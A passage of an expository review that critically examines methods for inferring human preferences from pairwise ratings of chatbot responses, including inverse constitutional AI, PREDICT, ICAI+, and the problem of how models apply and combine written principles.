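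The control is also too easy to beat. Only the active features describe ways in which the responses differ. People explaining a choice will naturally mention differences they can see, so some gap would appear even if the active features had no influence on the choice. Comparing active features that predict the choices with active features that don't would have been more informative.

Movva and his co-authors didn't need to contact the raters for this test, and none of the raters saw the features. Three machine learning researchers from outside the team looked at 47 of the features and found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful for learning what people prefer. These researchers hadn't made the choices themselves, so their approval suggests only that the descriptions are readable and useful to specialists.

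### From thousands of reasons to 21 categories

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) stay closer to inverse constitutional AI, because a language model proposes reasons for each choice. From 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, they kept the 18,319 that were in English and had a single question and a clear winner. They gave GPT-4o the question, both responses and the user's choice, and asked for the likely reasons at two levels of detail. In one example, the general preference was "conciseness" and the more specific one was "single-line lambda function", a very short piece of code.

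This produced 4,469 differently worded preferences. The researchers then had GPT-4o group similar ones in batches of fewer than 250, and repeated this until they had 230 categories. They kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. The most common were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness and relevance (15% each), and engagement (11%). Most comparisons had two categories.

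According to the abstract, these categories capture more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals". Elsewhere in the paper, the 89% is a share of the dataset or of the 4,469 preferences. It can't be a share of the preferences, because the counts for the 21 categories add up to 2,752, or 62%. It most likely measures how often the categories appear in the data. It can't measure how individual voters vary, because the method doesn't track them. The figure describes the reasons that GPT-4o wrote, many of which are similar enough to fit into a few broad groups.

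The method also lacks inverse constitutional AI's step of discarding principles that fail on other comparisons. It keeps any reason that GPT-4o gives often enough. GPT-4o is told which response won, and "clarity" is easy to attribute to almost any winner. Testing whether clarity predicts choices would require counting how often the clearer response lost.

GPT-4o also had to phrase every preference as something the user wanted more of, which makes unflattering explanations less likely. None of the 21 categories concerns refusals, although the strongest preference that Movva and his co-authors found in later and larger releases of Arena data was about them. Preferences about refusals may be hidden within a category such as "helpfulness" or "follows instructions".

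Some of the categories correspond to real differences between responses. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained two small language models on the choices that GPT-4o had attributed to each preference. Training on the "concise" choices cut the length of one model's responses by about 60%, but training on the "clarity" choices lowered the other model's clarity score, as judged by a language model. Training produced a significant improvement for only about 40% of the preferences. The researchers suggest that some preferences had too few examples and that their training method suits style better than factual accuracy. Neither explanation fits clarity well, since it had the most examples. The "clarity" label may cover too many different things.

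### Asking other people to guess the reason

To check the proposed reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 English-speaking US residents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each saw 20 questions from the Arena data, with both responses and an indication of which one people had preferred. They then ticked every reason that they thought applied, from six options in random order:

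| Option | Source of the reason |
|---|---|
| Proposed reason | GPT-4o's explanation of this choice |
| Same category and topic | a comparison on the same topic, with a reason in the same category |
| Same topic | any comparison on the same topic |
| Same category | any comparison with a reason in the same category |
| Random | any comparison in the dataset |
| "Other reason(s)" | none |

Participants ticked the proposed reason about 70% of the time, significantly more often than the random reason or the one from the same topic. They also favoured reasons from the right category over these controls, even reasons that GPT-4o had written for another conversation. Three language models, including GPT-4o, picked the proposed reason more than 90% of the time.

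The experiment tests whether a reason is plausible to a stranger. It can't confirm that reason, because the participants weren't the original raters and had no special knowledge of the raters' reasons. Participants were also asked why "most people" preferred the response, although an Arena vote records one visitor's choice.

It is lenient even as a test of plausibility, since many of the controls were easy to rule out. In the published example, a user wanted three concise statements that are true of both cars and computers. The choices included "statements are brief and to the point" and "concise explanation of the sonnet's theme". Participants could reject the second without knowing anything about preferences, because the request had nothing to do with a sonnet. A harder test would be to tell both GPT-4o and the participants that the losing response had won, and see whether participants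 found GPT-4o's explanations just as convincing.

Participants ticked "other reason(s)" in only 8.35% of cases, and Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that their categories cover more than 90% of real human preferences. That conclusion doesn't follow, because participants were guessing at a stranger's motives. They had little reason to tick "other" when a sensible answer was already on the list, even if the voter's real reason was one nobody else would think of.

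### Checking a guess against one user's other examples

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, try to learn the preferences of one user from very few examples. Their input is behaviour, such as emails that the user has written or the path that the user takes through a simple game. It contains no judgements of finished responses. The way they test their guesses could carry over to judgements, however. For a writing task, it works as follows:

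1. The assistant writes its own version of the user's text, following whatever preferences it has inferred so far.
2. If the two versions differ, a language model revises the inferred preferences to explain the difference, and the assistant tries again. This happens up to three times.
3. The language model splits the result into components. For example, a preference for writing as if events could happen, with emojis, becomes "write using conditional expressions" and "use emojis".
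4. The language model scores each component against the user's other examples, from −2 if an example strongly contradicts it to +2 if an example strongly confirms it. If the average is below 0.25, the component goes.

Suppose one email leads to the guesses "use emojis" and "mention the weather", and the user has written three others. If emojis score 2, 1 and −1, the average is 0.67 and the method keeps the guess. If the weather scores 1, −1 and −1, the average is −0.33 and the method discards it. If the method had left the two guesses together as one preference, it would have had to keep or discard both. It needs at least two examples to discard a guess, so a single bad score can't remove a correct one.

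The assistant's own draft serves as the rejected response in a comparison with the user's email. The comparison helps show which of the email's many properties set the user apart from a typical language model. But the user never saw the draft, so the differences between the texts don't show that the user would have rejected it.

All the users were simulated. In the game, a program collected objects on a grid of 25 squares according to one liked and one disliked colour, and one liked and one disliked shape. In the writing tasks, GPT-4o played users with assigned preferences such as "be blatantly sarcastic". A language model then scored how well the assistant's texts showed the true preferences, from −2 to +2.

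| Information given to the assistant | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | −1.49 | −1.07 |
| Preferences inferred by CIPHER, an earlier method | −0.58 | −0.04 |
| Preferences inferred by PREDICT | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| The user's past texts | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| PREDICT's preferences and the past texts | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| The true preferences | 1.68 | 1.84 |

On a scale where 0 means using no preferences and 100 means using the true ones, PREDICT beat CIPHER by 41 points. Most of this came from better prompts, since a stripped-down version that resembles CIPHER but uses the new prompts beat CIPHER by about 31 points. The refinements added roughly ten more. Testing components against other examples contributed 7 points in the game and about 5 and 2 points in the two writing tasks, which is modest given how much the results varied between runs. Splitting preferences into components brought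 the inferred preferences closer to the true ones but made no clear difference to the quality of the texts.

The past texts alone did as well as PREDICT on emails and better on summaries. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that examples convey a format, such as a screenplay, better than a description does, whereas PREDICT did better on tone. A written preference has the advantage that a user could read and correct it, but nobody tested this. The researchers left a full trial with people to future work.

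They also had to replace most of the planted preferences in the benchmark that came with CIPHER. Some, such as "clear", describe how a language model writes anyway, so inferring them correctly made little difference to the text. This is another reason to be cautious about treating clarity as the leading explanation of Arena votes.

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROSE, the direct successor to PREDICT. PROSE keeps the cycle of drafting and revising a description, but tests the components of every version instead of only the last. This is meant to avoid overfitting, in which a description matches the texts already seen but doesn't carry over to new ones. In tests with four language models, with GPT-4o again standing in for the users, PROSE improved on CIPHER by 33%. Adding PROSE's descriptions to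 the user's past texts improved on the texts alone by up to 9%.

The same check would be easy to apply to a rater's judgements, by inferring a preference from one comparison and testing it on the same rater's other comparisons. This would remove guesses that fit only one choice.

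## Tests on planted rules and recorded choices

Inverse constitutional AI did much better on some tests than on others. Findeis and colleagues tried it on planted rules, judgements from a crowd, two individual users and two demographic groups. They used models from 2024, mainly GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. In most tests they scored each constitution on the same comparisons used to produce it, so a high score may only mean that the constitution fits those comparisons.

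### Planted rules

GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the short texts for the planted datasets, ten pairs for each rule. The neutral rules were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The familiar rules were to prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers. To make the pet stories, the researchers asked the model for a funny story about a person and their cat and another about a person and their dog, then replaced both prompts with a request for a story about a pet.

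The researchers compared each constitution's picks with two simple alternatives, the same model's picks without a constitution and the inverse of those picks. The table shows the share of choices each approach reproduced, with GPT-3.5-Turbo for the planted rules and GPT-4o for AlpacaEval.

| Dataset | Scored on | Model alone | With a constitution | Model's picks inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rules | same 30 pairs | 37.8% | 86.7% | 62.2% |
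| Familiar rules | same 30 pairs | 100% | 92.2% | 0% |
| Familiar rules, reversed | same 30 pairs | 0% | 84.4% | 100% |
| AlpacaEval | 65 new pairs | 72.6% | 68.5% | 28.0% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 65 new pairs | 26.9% | 66.4% | 72.3% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed, larger set | 324 new pairs | 33.8% | 61.5% | about 66% |

(The last figure in the table is simply 100% minus 33.8%.)

Planted rules are useful because the researchers know the right answer and can compare it with the constitution. The best constitution for the reversed rules scored 100%. It included a principle favouring inaccurate information, which is the planted rule, and another favouring incorrect details about the US capital. The second principle is narrow because all ten pairs for that rule asked for the capital of the United States, and the false answer always defended Paris. Both principles fit the ten pairs, so the data could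 not distinguish a general rule about truth from one about the US capital.

Some constitutions recovered the rules only indirectly. The worst one for the neutral rules, at 73%, favoured "a tangy treat" rather than lemon specifically. It also favoured responses that mention a specific flavour, which cannot distinguish a response that recommends lemon from one that recommends raspberry.

The paper gives the colour rule as green over blue, but the best constitution for the neutral rules reproduced 29 of 30 choices with two of its five principles favouring blue. If the labels had favoured green, a model following those principles would have missed most of the ten colour pairs and scored around 67% at best. Most likely, the labels favoured blue and the paper misstates the rule. If so, the method recovered the rule in the data, which is slight evidence in its favour.

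### New choices from a crowd

The researchers used AlpacaEval to test how well constitutions predict raters' choices. They took the majority choice of the four raters on each pair, derived constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o reproduced slightly fewer choices with a constitution than without one.

This doesn't show that the constitutions were wrong. Developers train models such as GPT-4o on human preferences, so GPT-4o already tends to choose as these raters do. An accurate constitution would mostly describe what it does anyway, and its score would be just as high with a useless constitution that it ignored. In the extreme case, the familiar planted rules, GPT-3.5-Turbo got every pair right on its own, so a constitution could lower its score but not raise it, however well it described the rules. Real raters also limit how high a score can go, because they often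 disagree with one another and don't always repeat their own choices.

To leave more room for improvement, Findeis and colleagues reversed every AlpacaEval label. On the larger reversed set, GPT-4o agreed with 61% of the labels when it had a constitution and 34% when it didn't. The constitutions must have contained some information about the labels, since none of the test pairs were used to produce the constitutions. A small reward model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same reversed judgements agreed with only 50% of the labels.

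The constitutions may have conveyed something very simple, though. Inverting GPT-4o's own picks would have given about 66% on the larger set, and did give 72% on the smaller one. A constitution equivalent to "select the worse response" could therefore have done at least as well as the ones the method produced. The researchers suspect that a few unflattering principles can put the model into an "opposite persona", so that it reverses its usual choices even where none of the principles applies. Few real people prefer the worse answer to everything, so success on reversed labels is weak evidence that the method would find an ordinary person's mixture of common and unusual tastes.

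A less artificial test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with the raters' original choices. The researchers derived constitutions from 100 comparisons of each kind and applied them to 1,000 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, reproduced more choices with a matching constitution than without one, and did poorly with a constitution from the other dataset. This is better evidence that constitutions can predict choices, but the two datasets differ broadly. Every harmlessness constitution contained a principle against promoting illegal acts, which anyone who knew the dataset's purpose could have written.

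### Two users and two groups

To study individual preferences, Findeis and colleagues picked two Chatbot Arena users who seemed to differ, one with 12 judgements and one with nine. For group preferences, they used PRISM, whose raters come from many countries. In an earlier analysis of PRISM, raters born in one region (Group A) had ranked the model Mistral-7B unusually high, and raters born in another (Group B) had ranked Llama-2-7B unusually low. The researchers kept 30 pairs in which Group A chose Mistral-7B and 80 in which Group B rejected Llama-2-7B. They did not hold back any judgements in any of these tests.

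| Whose judgements | Number | GPT-4o alone | With their own constitution | With the other's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 12 | 83.3% | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| User B | 9 | 88.9% | 94.4% | 79.6% |
| Group A | 30 | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Group B | 80 | 57.1% | 61.5% | 37.9% |

Without a constitution, GPT-4o reproduced ten of User A's 12 choices and eight of User B's nine, which left three to improve on. With a constitution, it reproduced on average about one more choice for User A and half a choice more for User B.

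The researchers had prompted for rules specific to each conversation. One principle for User A favours responses that are accurate about the timeline of the Beatles, and another favours those that give context for the word "plagiarism". A rule like this can correct one missed judgement without predicting what the user will want later. Findeis and colleagues accept the lack of held-out data because they wanted to explain these particular choices rather than predict others. But fitting the same few judgements can't show that an explanation is right either, because there is no planted rule to compare it with and no new choice to test it on.

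The group results have a different problem. Group A's constitutions mostly favour concise answers without repetition, while Group B's often favour detail. The paper suggests that Group A likes Mistral-7B because it is concise. But Mistral-7B wins all 30 pairs, so any consistent description of how its answers differ from those of other models will fit, whether or not the difference influenced anyone. The researchers left out the comparisons that Mistral-7B lost. If it also tends to be more concise in those, conciseness doesn't explain why it won the others.

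Group A's constitutions reproduced only 38% of Group B's choices, but this failure to transfer doesn't make the explanation more convincing. We would expect the same result if Llama-2-7B's answers were often the shorter ones in Group B's pairs, and the two models could differ in this way even if both groups had the same taste in length. To compare the groups, the researchers would need both groups' judgements on similar pairs, with wins and losses for each model.

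*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for measuring the style and manner of responses, has separate measures for how far a trait distinguishes one model from others and how strongly raters' choices are associated with that trait. The PRISM test does not separate the two.

### How strong is the preference for long answers?

The largest experiment in the original paper was a search for biases. GPT-4o-mini generated 400 candidate principles and tested them on 1,000 comparisons, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues then selected the principles that looked like undesirable biases and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons. With so many comparisons, chance is much less of a concern than in the tests on individual users.

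They report that Arena and PRISM strongly favour overly lengthy responses. The principle behind this claim is "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". Its accuracy was 57.1% on Arena, 57.7% on PRISM and 52.2% on AlpacaEval. Its coverage was about 97% on both Arena and PRISM.

The effect on Arena and PRISM is real but not strong. On Arena, the principle was right about 2,840 times and wrong about 2,130 times, a gap that chance would almost never produce. In 57% of these choices, people picked the response that the annotator model had called overly long. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a score gap of about 0.29, compared with the gap of 2 that gave 88% in Maria's example.

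*Feedback Forensics* introduced a measure that makes it easier to compare principles with different coverage. It is called strength and runs from −1 to 1. When guessing would give 50% agreement, the formula simplifies to

strength = coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1)

This is the net score from inverse constitutional AI divided by the number of comparisons. For the rule about long responses on Arena, it gives 0.971 × 0.142, or about 0.14. For the plainer trait "is more verbose", Findeis and colleagues used the toolkit and measured 0.16 on general Arena data and between 0.30 and 0.37 for the human raters in another dataset, MultiPref. So raters can favour long answers more than twice as much as in the data that the original paper described as strongly biased. The strongest trait they found on the Arena data, structured formatting, scored only 0.17, so no single trait predicts Arena votes well,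 though length is among the better predictors.

The word "overly" is harder to defend than "strongly", because it's unlikely that one answer was too long in 97% of pairs. The annotator model probably just chose the longer one, and a principle favouring the "more concise and structured" response gave nearly the opposite result, at 42.9% on Arena. A principle favouring redundant information matched raters' choices only 39.7% of the time on Arena and 35.1% on PRISM, so raters usually chose the response without the redundancy. A mild preference for longer answers, perhaps because they contain more, fits this evidence much better than a preference for padding. The unflattering wording may come from the prompt, which told the model that the raters were looking for bad responses.

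Small samples were also misleading about redundancy. In the tests on AlpacaEval's original labels, three of the six constitutions contained a principle favouring verbose or redundant responses. In the later search, the rule about redundant information applied to only about 47 of the 648 AlpacaEval pairs and was right on 21 of them, no better than guessing. The search used a different model to apply the rule, which may explain some of the difference.

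The principle favouring a numbered list was a better predictor. It was right on 73.4% of the AlpacaEval pairs it covered and 71.6% of the PRISM pairs, though it covered fewer than a fifth of the pairs in either dataset. Another principle, favouring responses that emphasise neutrality over information, was right on 58.0% of the PRISM pairs it covered but only 40.8% on Arena. The PRISM figure seems to conflict with the finding by Movva and his co-authors that PRISM raters disliked responses that wouldn't give an opinion. The two teams used different descriptions and annotator models, and only Movva and his co-authors held length constant, so neither result settles what these raters thought of neutrality.

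### Different explanations for the same choices

Larger datasets reduce the role of luck, but when two rules predict the same choices, more comparisons of the same kind won't distinguish them, as with Maria's first four pairs. Such ties are unavoidable in small datasets. With three possible votes on each comparison, there are only 3⁹, or 19,683, possible sets of votes on nine judgements. There are far more possible ten-word rules, so many of them must produce identical votes. Exact ties become rarer as judgements accumulate, but near-ties remain. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, which repeated the method with newer models in 2026, also found that constitutions with different content can reproduce choices equally well.

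A comparison like Maria's fifth pair can often break this kind of tie, but not always, because a person's choice depends on how they decide as well as on what they want.

### What people want and how they choose

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem in its most general form. They describe a person by two things that nobody can observe: a reward function R, which assigns a value to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour, or policy, is π = p(R). They assume that the observer already knows π completely, so watching the person for longer can't help.

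Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is very short. Take a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π, and the equation holds for every R. Suppose that Maria always picks the longer answer. At least three accounts predict exactly this:

| What Maria wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Longer answers | She picks what she values most |
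| Shorter answers | She picks what she values least |
| She doesn't care about length | She picks the longer answer out of habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to rule out the second account, even though it sounds absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. A program for Maria's behaviour needs only a few more lines to add "and she wants whatever she does", "and she wants the opposite of whatever she does" or "and she wants nothing". All three accounts are therefore close to the simplest possible.

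A realistic account would probably need a longer program, because it has to describe a person's actual biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing the realistic account takes almost no extra code, only a minus sign in front of both the values and the planner. The reversed account gives the person the opposite preferences, but it is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour.

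The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because somebody could design one in which the true account is very short. It also relies on the conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex than the degenerate ones, which is supported by examples but not proved. The compatibility result needs neither assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what someone wants requires "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as a mistake. People routinely make these assumptions when they interpret one another, and largely agree on them. Researchers commonly assume that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its value, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula when there are two options. This assumption allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, so if length regularly misleads raters, the inferred values will include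 a preference for length.

The search for biases also relied on an assumption of this kind. Findeis and colleagues treat a tendency to choose long answers as a possible bias, while few people would object to a tendency to choose truthful ones. The choices support both rules in the same way, so the data can't show that one is a flaw and the other a preference. That distinction depends on a sensible opinion about what raters ought to want, or would want if they thought about it.

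All three accounts of Maria predict the same choices, so a developer who only wants to know which answer she will pick can use any of them. The differences matter when someone acts on the inferred preference, for example by training a model to write ever longer answers for a person who prefers short ones.

Asking Maria what she wants would help, but it also requires an assumption, namely that people are usually right about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order. The theorem doesn't imply that such answers are worthless, and researchers can study how far to trust them.

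### Describing a dataset

Findeis and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. They reply that a constitution describes a dataset, not anyone's reasoning. On the page that hosts their code, they write that the judgements "appear to follow" the principles. In *Feedback Forensics*, they say that raters "encourage" a trait, but add that they mean only a correlation and that the raters may not have intended it.

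This reply is a good defence of using constitutions to check training data for rules that a reward model might learn. Developers can then remove some of the comparisons that support an unwanted rule, or add others that contradict it. But a constitution without harmful principles doesn't show that the data is free of harmful biases. Findeis and colleagues warn that the method will probably miss some, especially social and cultural biases that affect only a small part of the data. The filter for minimum coverage makes such omissions more likely.

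It also defends using a constitution to label new responses, as in the test on Anthropic's data. For this use, the constitution only has to predict raters' choices, and its predictions can be tested against held-out judgements.

The reply doesn't support explanations of why a group prefers a model. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could pick the most insulting of several equally good explanations and use it to make discriminatory claims about a demographic group. Yet they present the PRISM test as a way to learn why two groups judged certain models differently. The suggestion that Group A valued conciseness goes beyond describing 30 comparisons.

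An assistant could use a personal constitution to choose between draft answers. The constitution would then only need to predict the user's choices, but the tests with nine and 12 judgements didn't establish that it could. If the assistant instead told the user "you prefer answers with a definite ending", it would be making a claim about the person that neither those tests nor the authors' reply would support.

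## How far the result depends on the model applying the principles

Findeis and colleagues tested whether constitutions transfer between models by giving three models a constitution that GPT-4o had written for the reversed AlpacaEval labels. On the same new pairs, GPT-4o reproduced 70.0% of the labels, Claude 3 Haiku 59.7% and Claude 3 Opus 58.9%. All three did far better with the constitution than without it, which they found promising. Since the constitution was identical each time, the 11-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus must come from how the models applied it.

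In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (June 2026), Clifford, Amir and colleagues, including Findeis, argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule. It includes some things that matter but doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict or when none quite fits, so whoever applies the list has to decide those cases.

### Three roles and one pair of responses

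A single language model can fill three separate roles. The discoverer proposes principles, the annotator votes on a pair of responses under each principle, and the executor makes the final choice. The executor can also be a simple formula that combines the votes, instead of a language model that reads the constitution and the two responses itself.

Suppose that Maria asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. Response A gives detailed steps in a brisk tone, and response B gives two polite sentences. Her constitution has three principles:

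| Order | Select the response that... | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives more specific instructions | A |
| 2 | is more concise | B |
| 3 | is more polite | B |

Majority vote picks B by two to one. Priority vote picks A, because it uses only the first principle on the list that applies. Both methods follow the constitution, which leaves open whether specific instructions outrank the other two qualities or count equally with them. Small edits to the list also affect the two methods differently. Adding "uses fewer words" would give brevity a second vote under majority vote but wouldn't change the priority vote. Moving politeness to the top would reverse the priority vote without affecting the majority vote.

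Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, make the same argument with weights. In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in at most 12 words, so each meets two of four criteria. If the first answer's criteria weigh 0.35 each and the other two weigh 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the scores, so the criteria alone don't determine which answer wins.

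Models often pick a winner even when their instructions tell them not to. Pan and colleagues told six smaller models which response was better on each of five criteria, and instructed them to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. They also explicitly told the models not to count criteria. The models handled every clear case correctly, but they named a winner in between 9% and 81% of the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response again after the researchers swapped the labels A and B, and that response was always the one that was better on more criteria.

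Models that reasoned at length before answering almost never broke the rule. But when no rule settled the trade-offs, GPT-6.1-sol, a recent frontier model, named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, and in 119 of those it didn't mention the assumption that its choice required.

### The same principles with different executors

Clifford and colleagues measured how much the executor, the model that applies the principles, matters across six language models and three datasets, 18 combinations in all. They derived principles from 520 AlpacaEval pairs, 800 Chatbot Arena pairs and 800 PRISM pairs, and held back 128, 400 and 400 pairs respectively for testing. They built each 30-principle constitution by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved the accuracy of majority vote on the training pairs. They then gave the same principles to five executors.

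| Executor | Accuracy, training pairs | Accuracy, new pairs | Agreement with the language model, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 66.4% | 64.5% | |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 73.4% |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% | 71.0% |
| Single decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| LightGBM, which combines many trees | 68.8% | 61.3% | 72.8% |

Using the same principles, a language model and majority vote chose the same response for 73.4% of new pairs, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. In the other 26.6%, exactly one of them must have matched the recorded choice. Based on the two accuracy figures, the language model did so for about 15 pairs in every 100 and majority vote for about 11. The language model was therefore more accurate overall, but where the two differed, it matched the recorded choice only slightly more often than a coin flip would.

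Clifford and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the lack of instructions for combining principles, but a language model that reads the constitution directly may also interpret a principle differently from the annotator model. Comparing majority vote with priority vote avoids this problem, because both use the same votes. They agreed on 83.4% of new pairs, so changing the formula alone altered about one choice in six.

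Majority vote did almost nine points worse on the new pairs than on the training pairs, while the language model did only two points worse. Part of majority vote's drop is to be expected, because the researchers had picked the principles to suit it. The principles themselves also did worse on new pairs. Averaged over the 18 combinations, a principle was right on about 71% of the training pairs it covered and 60% of the new ones.

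The language model was less affected, probably because it relied less on the list. Clifford and colleagues point out that it can ignore a bad principle, interpret a vague one sensibly and add its own criteria. This helps it predict choices but makes the constitution a worse explanation of them, since some of the accuracy comes from preferences the model already had, as in the 2024 tests on AlpacaEval.

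### The same principle with different readers

Even the votes depend on how the model interprets each principle. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to minimise harm, which a model could take to mean only physical harm, or also emotional harm and damage to someone's reputation. Principles such as "is more engaging" leave at least as much room for interpretation.

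Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models apply all 60. Two models agreed on whether a principle applied to a pair 82.8% of the time. When both thought that it did, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time. (The paper also gives a figure of 73.0%, which belongs to the rewritten principles described below.)

These figures need a baseline, because a model doesn't always agree with itself. When the researchers repeated the test with the same model, it gave the same vote 80.5% of the time, even at the setting meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible. Using a different model lowered agreement by about another eight points. Much of that drop came from the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, which agreed with the others on only about 66% of votes. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with each other on 79.9%, almost as often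 as an average model agreed with itself. The figures for individual pairs of models are rough because they come from only three datasets, but they suggest that capable models differ less in how they read a principle than the overall average implies.

Newer models still disagree when they apply the same criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged whether research reports met 931 written criteria, and gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.53, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

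Two models can agree with each other and still both differ from people. In the MultiPref dataset, Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs of responses where all four raters agreed on how the two compared in helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and where each response was better on at least one of these criteria. Under the rule from their earlier test, neither response should win. GPT-6.1-sol nevertheless named a winner in 16 of 45 usable answers, and three other models did so more often. All four models followed the rule, but they judged the criteria differently from all four raters, so they found no disadvantage in one of the responses.

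The principles also depend on which model discovers them. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini produced constitutions that reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices, but the principles had little in common. DeepSeek's included showing an understanding of the user's concern and attending to relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice about cash flow. Someone reading only one of these constitutions would get a very different impression of what the raters cared about than someone reading only the other. Clifford and colleagues selected this example because the scores were so close, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

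### ICAI+

Their proposed improvement, ICAI+, tests each principle while the search is still going on, instead of generating hundreds and sorting them afterwards. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model proposes a principle, and an annotator model applies it to a growing sample of training pairs, up to 100.
2. The method discards the principle if it applies to too few pairs (the minimum was 2% or 4%) or is right on too few of them (usually under 55%).
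3. If the principle passes but is still right less than about 65% of the time, a language model rewrites it. The model sees pairs that the principle got wrong and pairs that it got right, and tries to correct the errors without losing the successes.
4. The search continues until the method has 50 principles, from which the researchers again select 30.

The rewriting typically adds a condition. For example, one principle favours concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Such conditions partly supply the request-dependent rules that Henneking and Beger found missing.

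| Measured on new pairs | Original principles | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, language model as executor | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy, majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between these two executors | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Agreement between models on whether a principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Agreement between models on which response it favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the two ICAI+ accuracies as 67% and 66%, but the 18 individual results average 65.5% and 64.6%, as the table shows. On either set of figures, ICAI+ nearly closed the gap between majority vote and the language model. Majority vote improved on all three datasets, whereas the language model's gain came entirely from AlpacaEval, the smallest test set. ICAI+ therefore did little to improve the best available predictions. Its main achievement was producing principles that still work when a simple,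 visible formula combines them.

The new principles are much broader. On average, each applied to about 50% of new pairs, compared with 17% before, and was right slightly more often. Rewriting seems to have contributed, since majority votes among rewritten principles were significantly more accurate than votes among principles that passed the filter unchanged. But some are broad because they have very little content. One, which few people would disagree with, favours accurate, complete information with neither too many words nor too little detail.

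ICAI+ barely changed how consistently different models read the principles, though the models agreed slightly less often on when a principle applies, mainly because of GPT-5.4-nano. Adding an exception to a principle gives the model another phrase to interpret. To apply "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy", for example, it has to decide how much detail is excessive. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's observation that rules for interpreting other rules also need interpretation, so they can reduce uncertainty but never eliminate it.

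More careful wording can reduce disagreement between models, but how much depends on the task. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), detailed definitions for each category cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 when they sorted real conversations into categories. These definitions are far longer than a 20-word principle, and sorting a conversation into a defined category depends less on taste than choosing the better of two answers. Still, the result shows that a good part of the disagreement between models comes from rules that aren't detailed enough.

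More agreement between models doesn't bring them closer to people, however. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models score texts against published guidelines, found the clauses they disagreed on most, and had another model clarify those clauses. For news summaries, the clearer wording raised agreement among the five models by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. For medical conversations and casual chat, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards Han and Kim had set in advance. They used no human ratings to guide the rewriting, whereas ICAI+ corrects its principles against raters' choices and so has a better chance of increasing agreement with raters. But the rise from 73.4% to 78.4% measures agreement between two executors, and only the accuracy figures measure agreement with the raters.

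### Why a small decision tree can't count votes

The single decision tree was the least accurate executor with both sets of principles. It is also the easiest to read, which is why *Democratic ICAI* uses one. Clifford and colleagues explain the tree's lower accuracy with a short proof that no small tree can reproduce majority vote.

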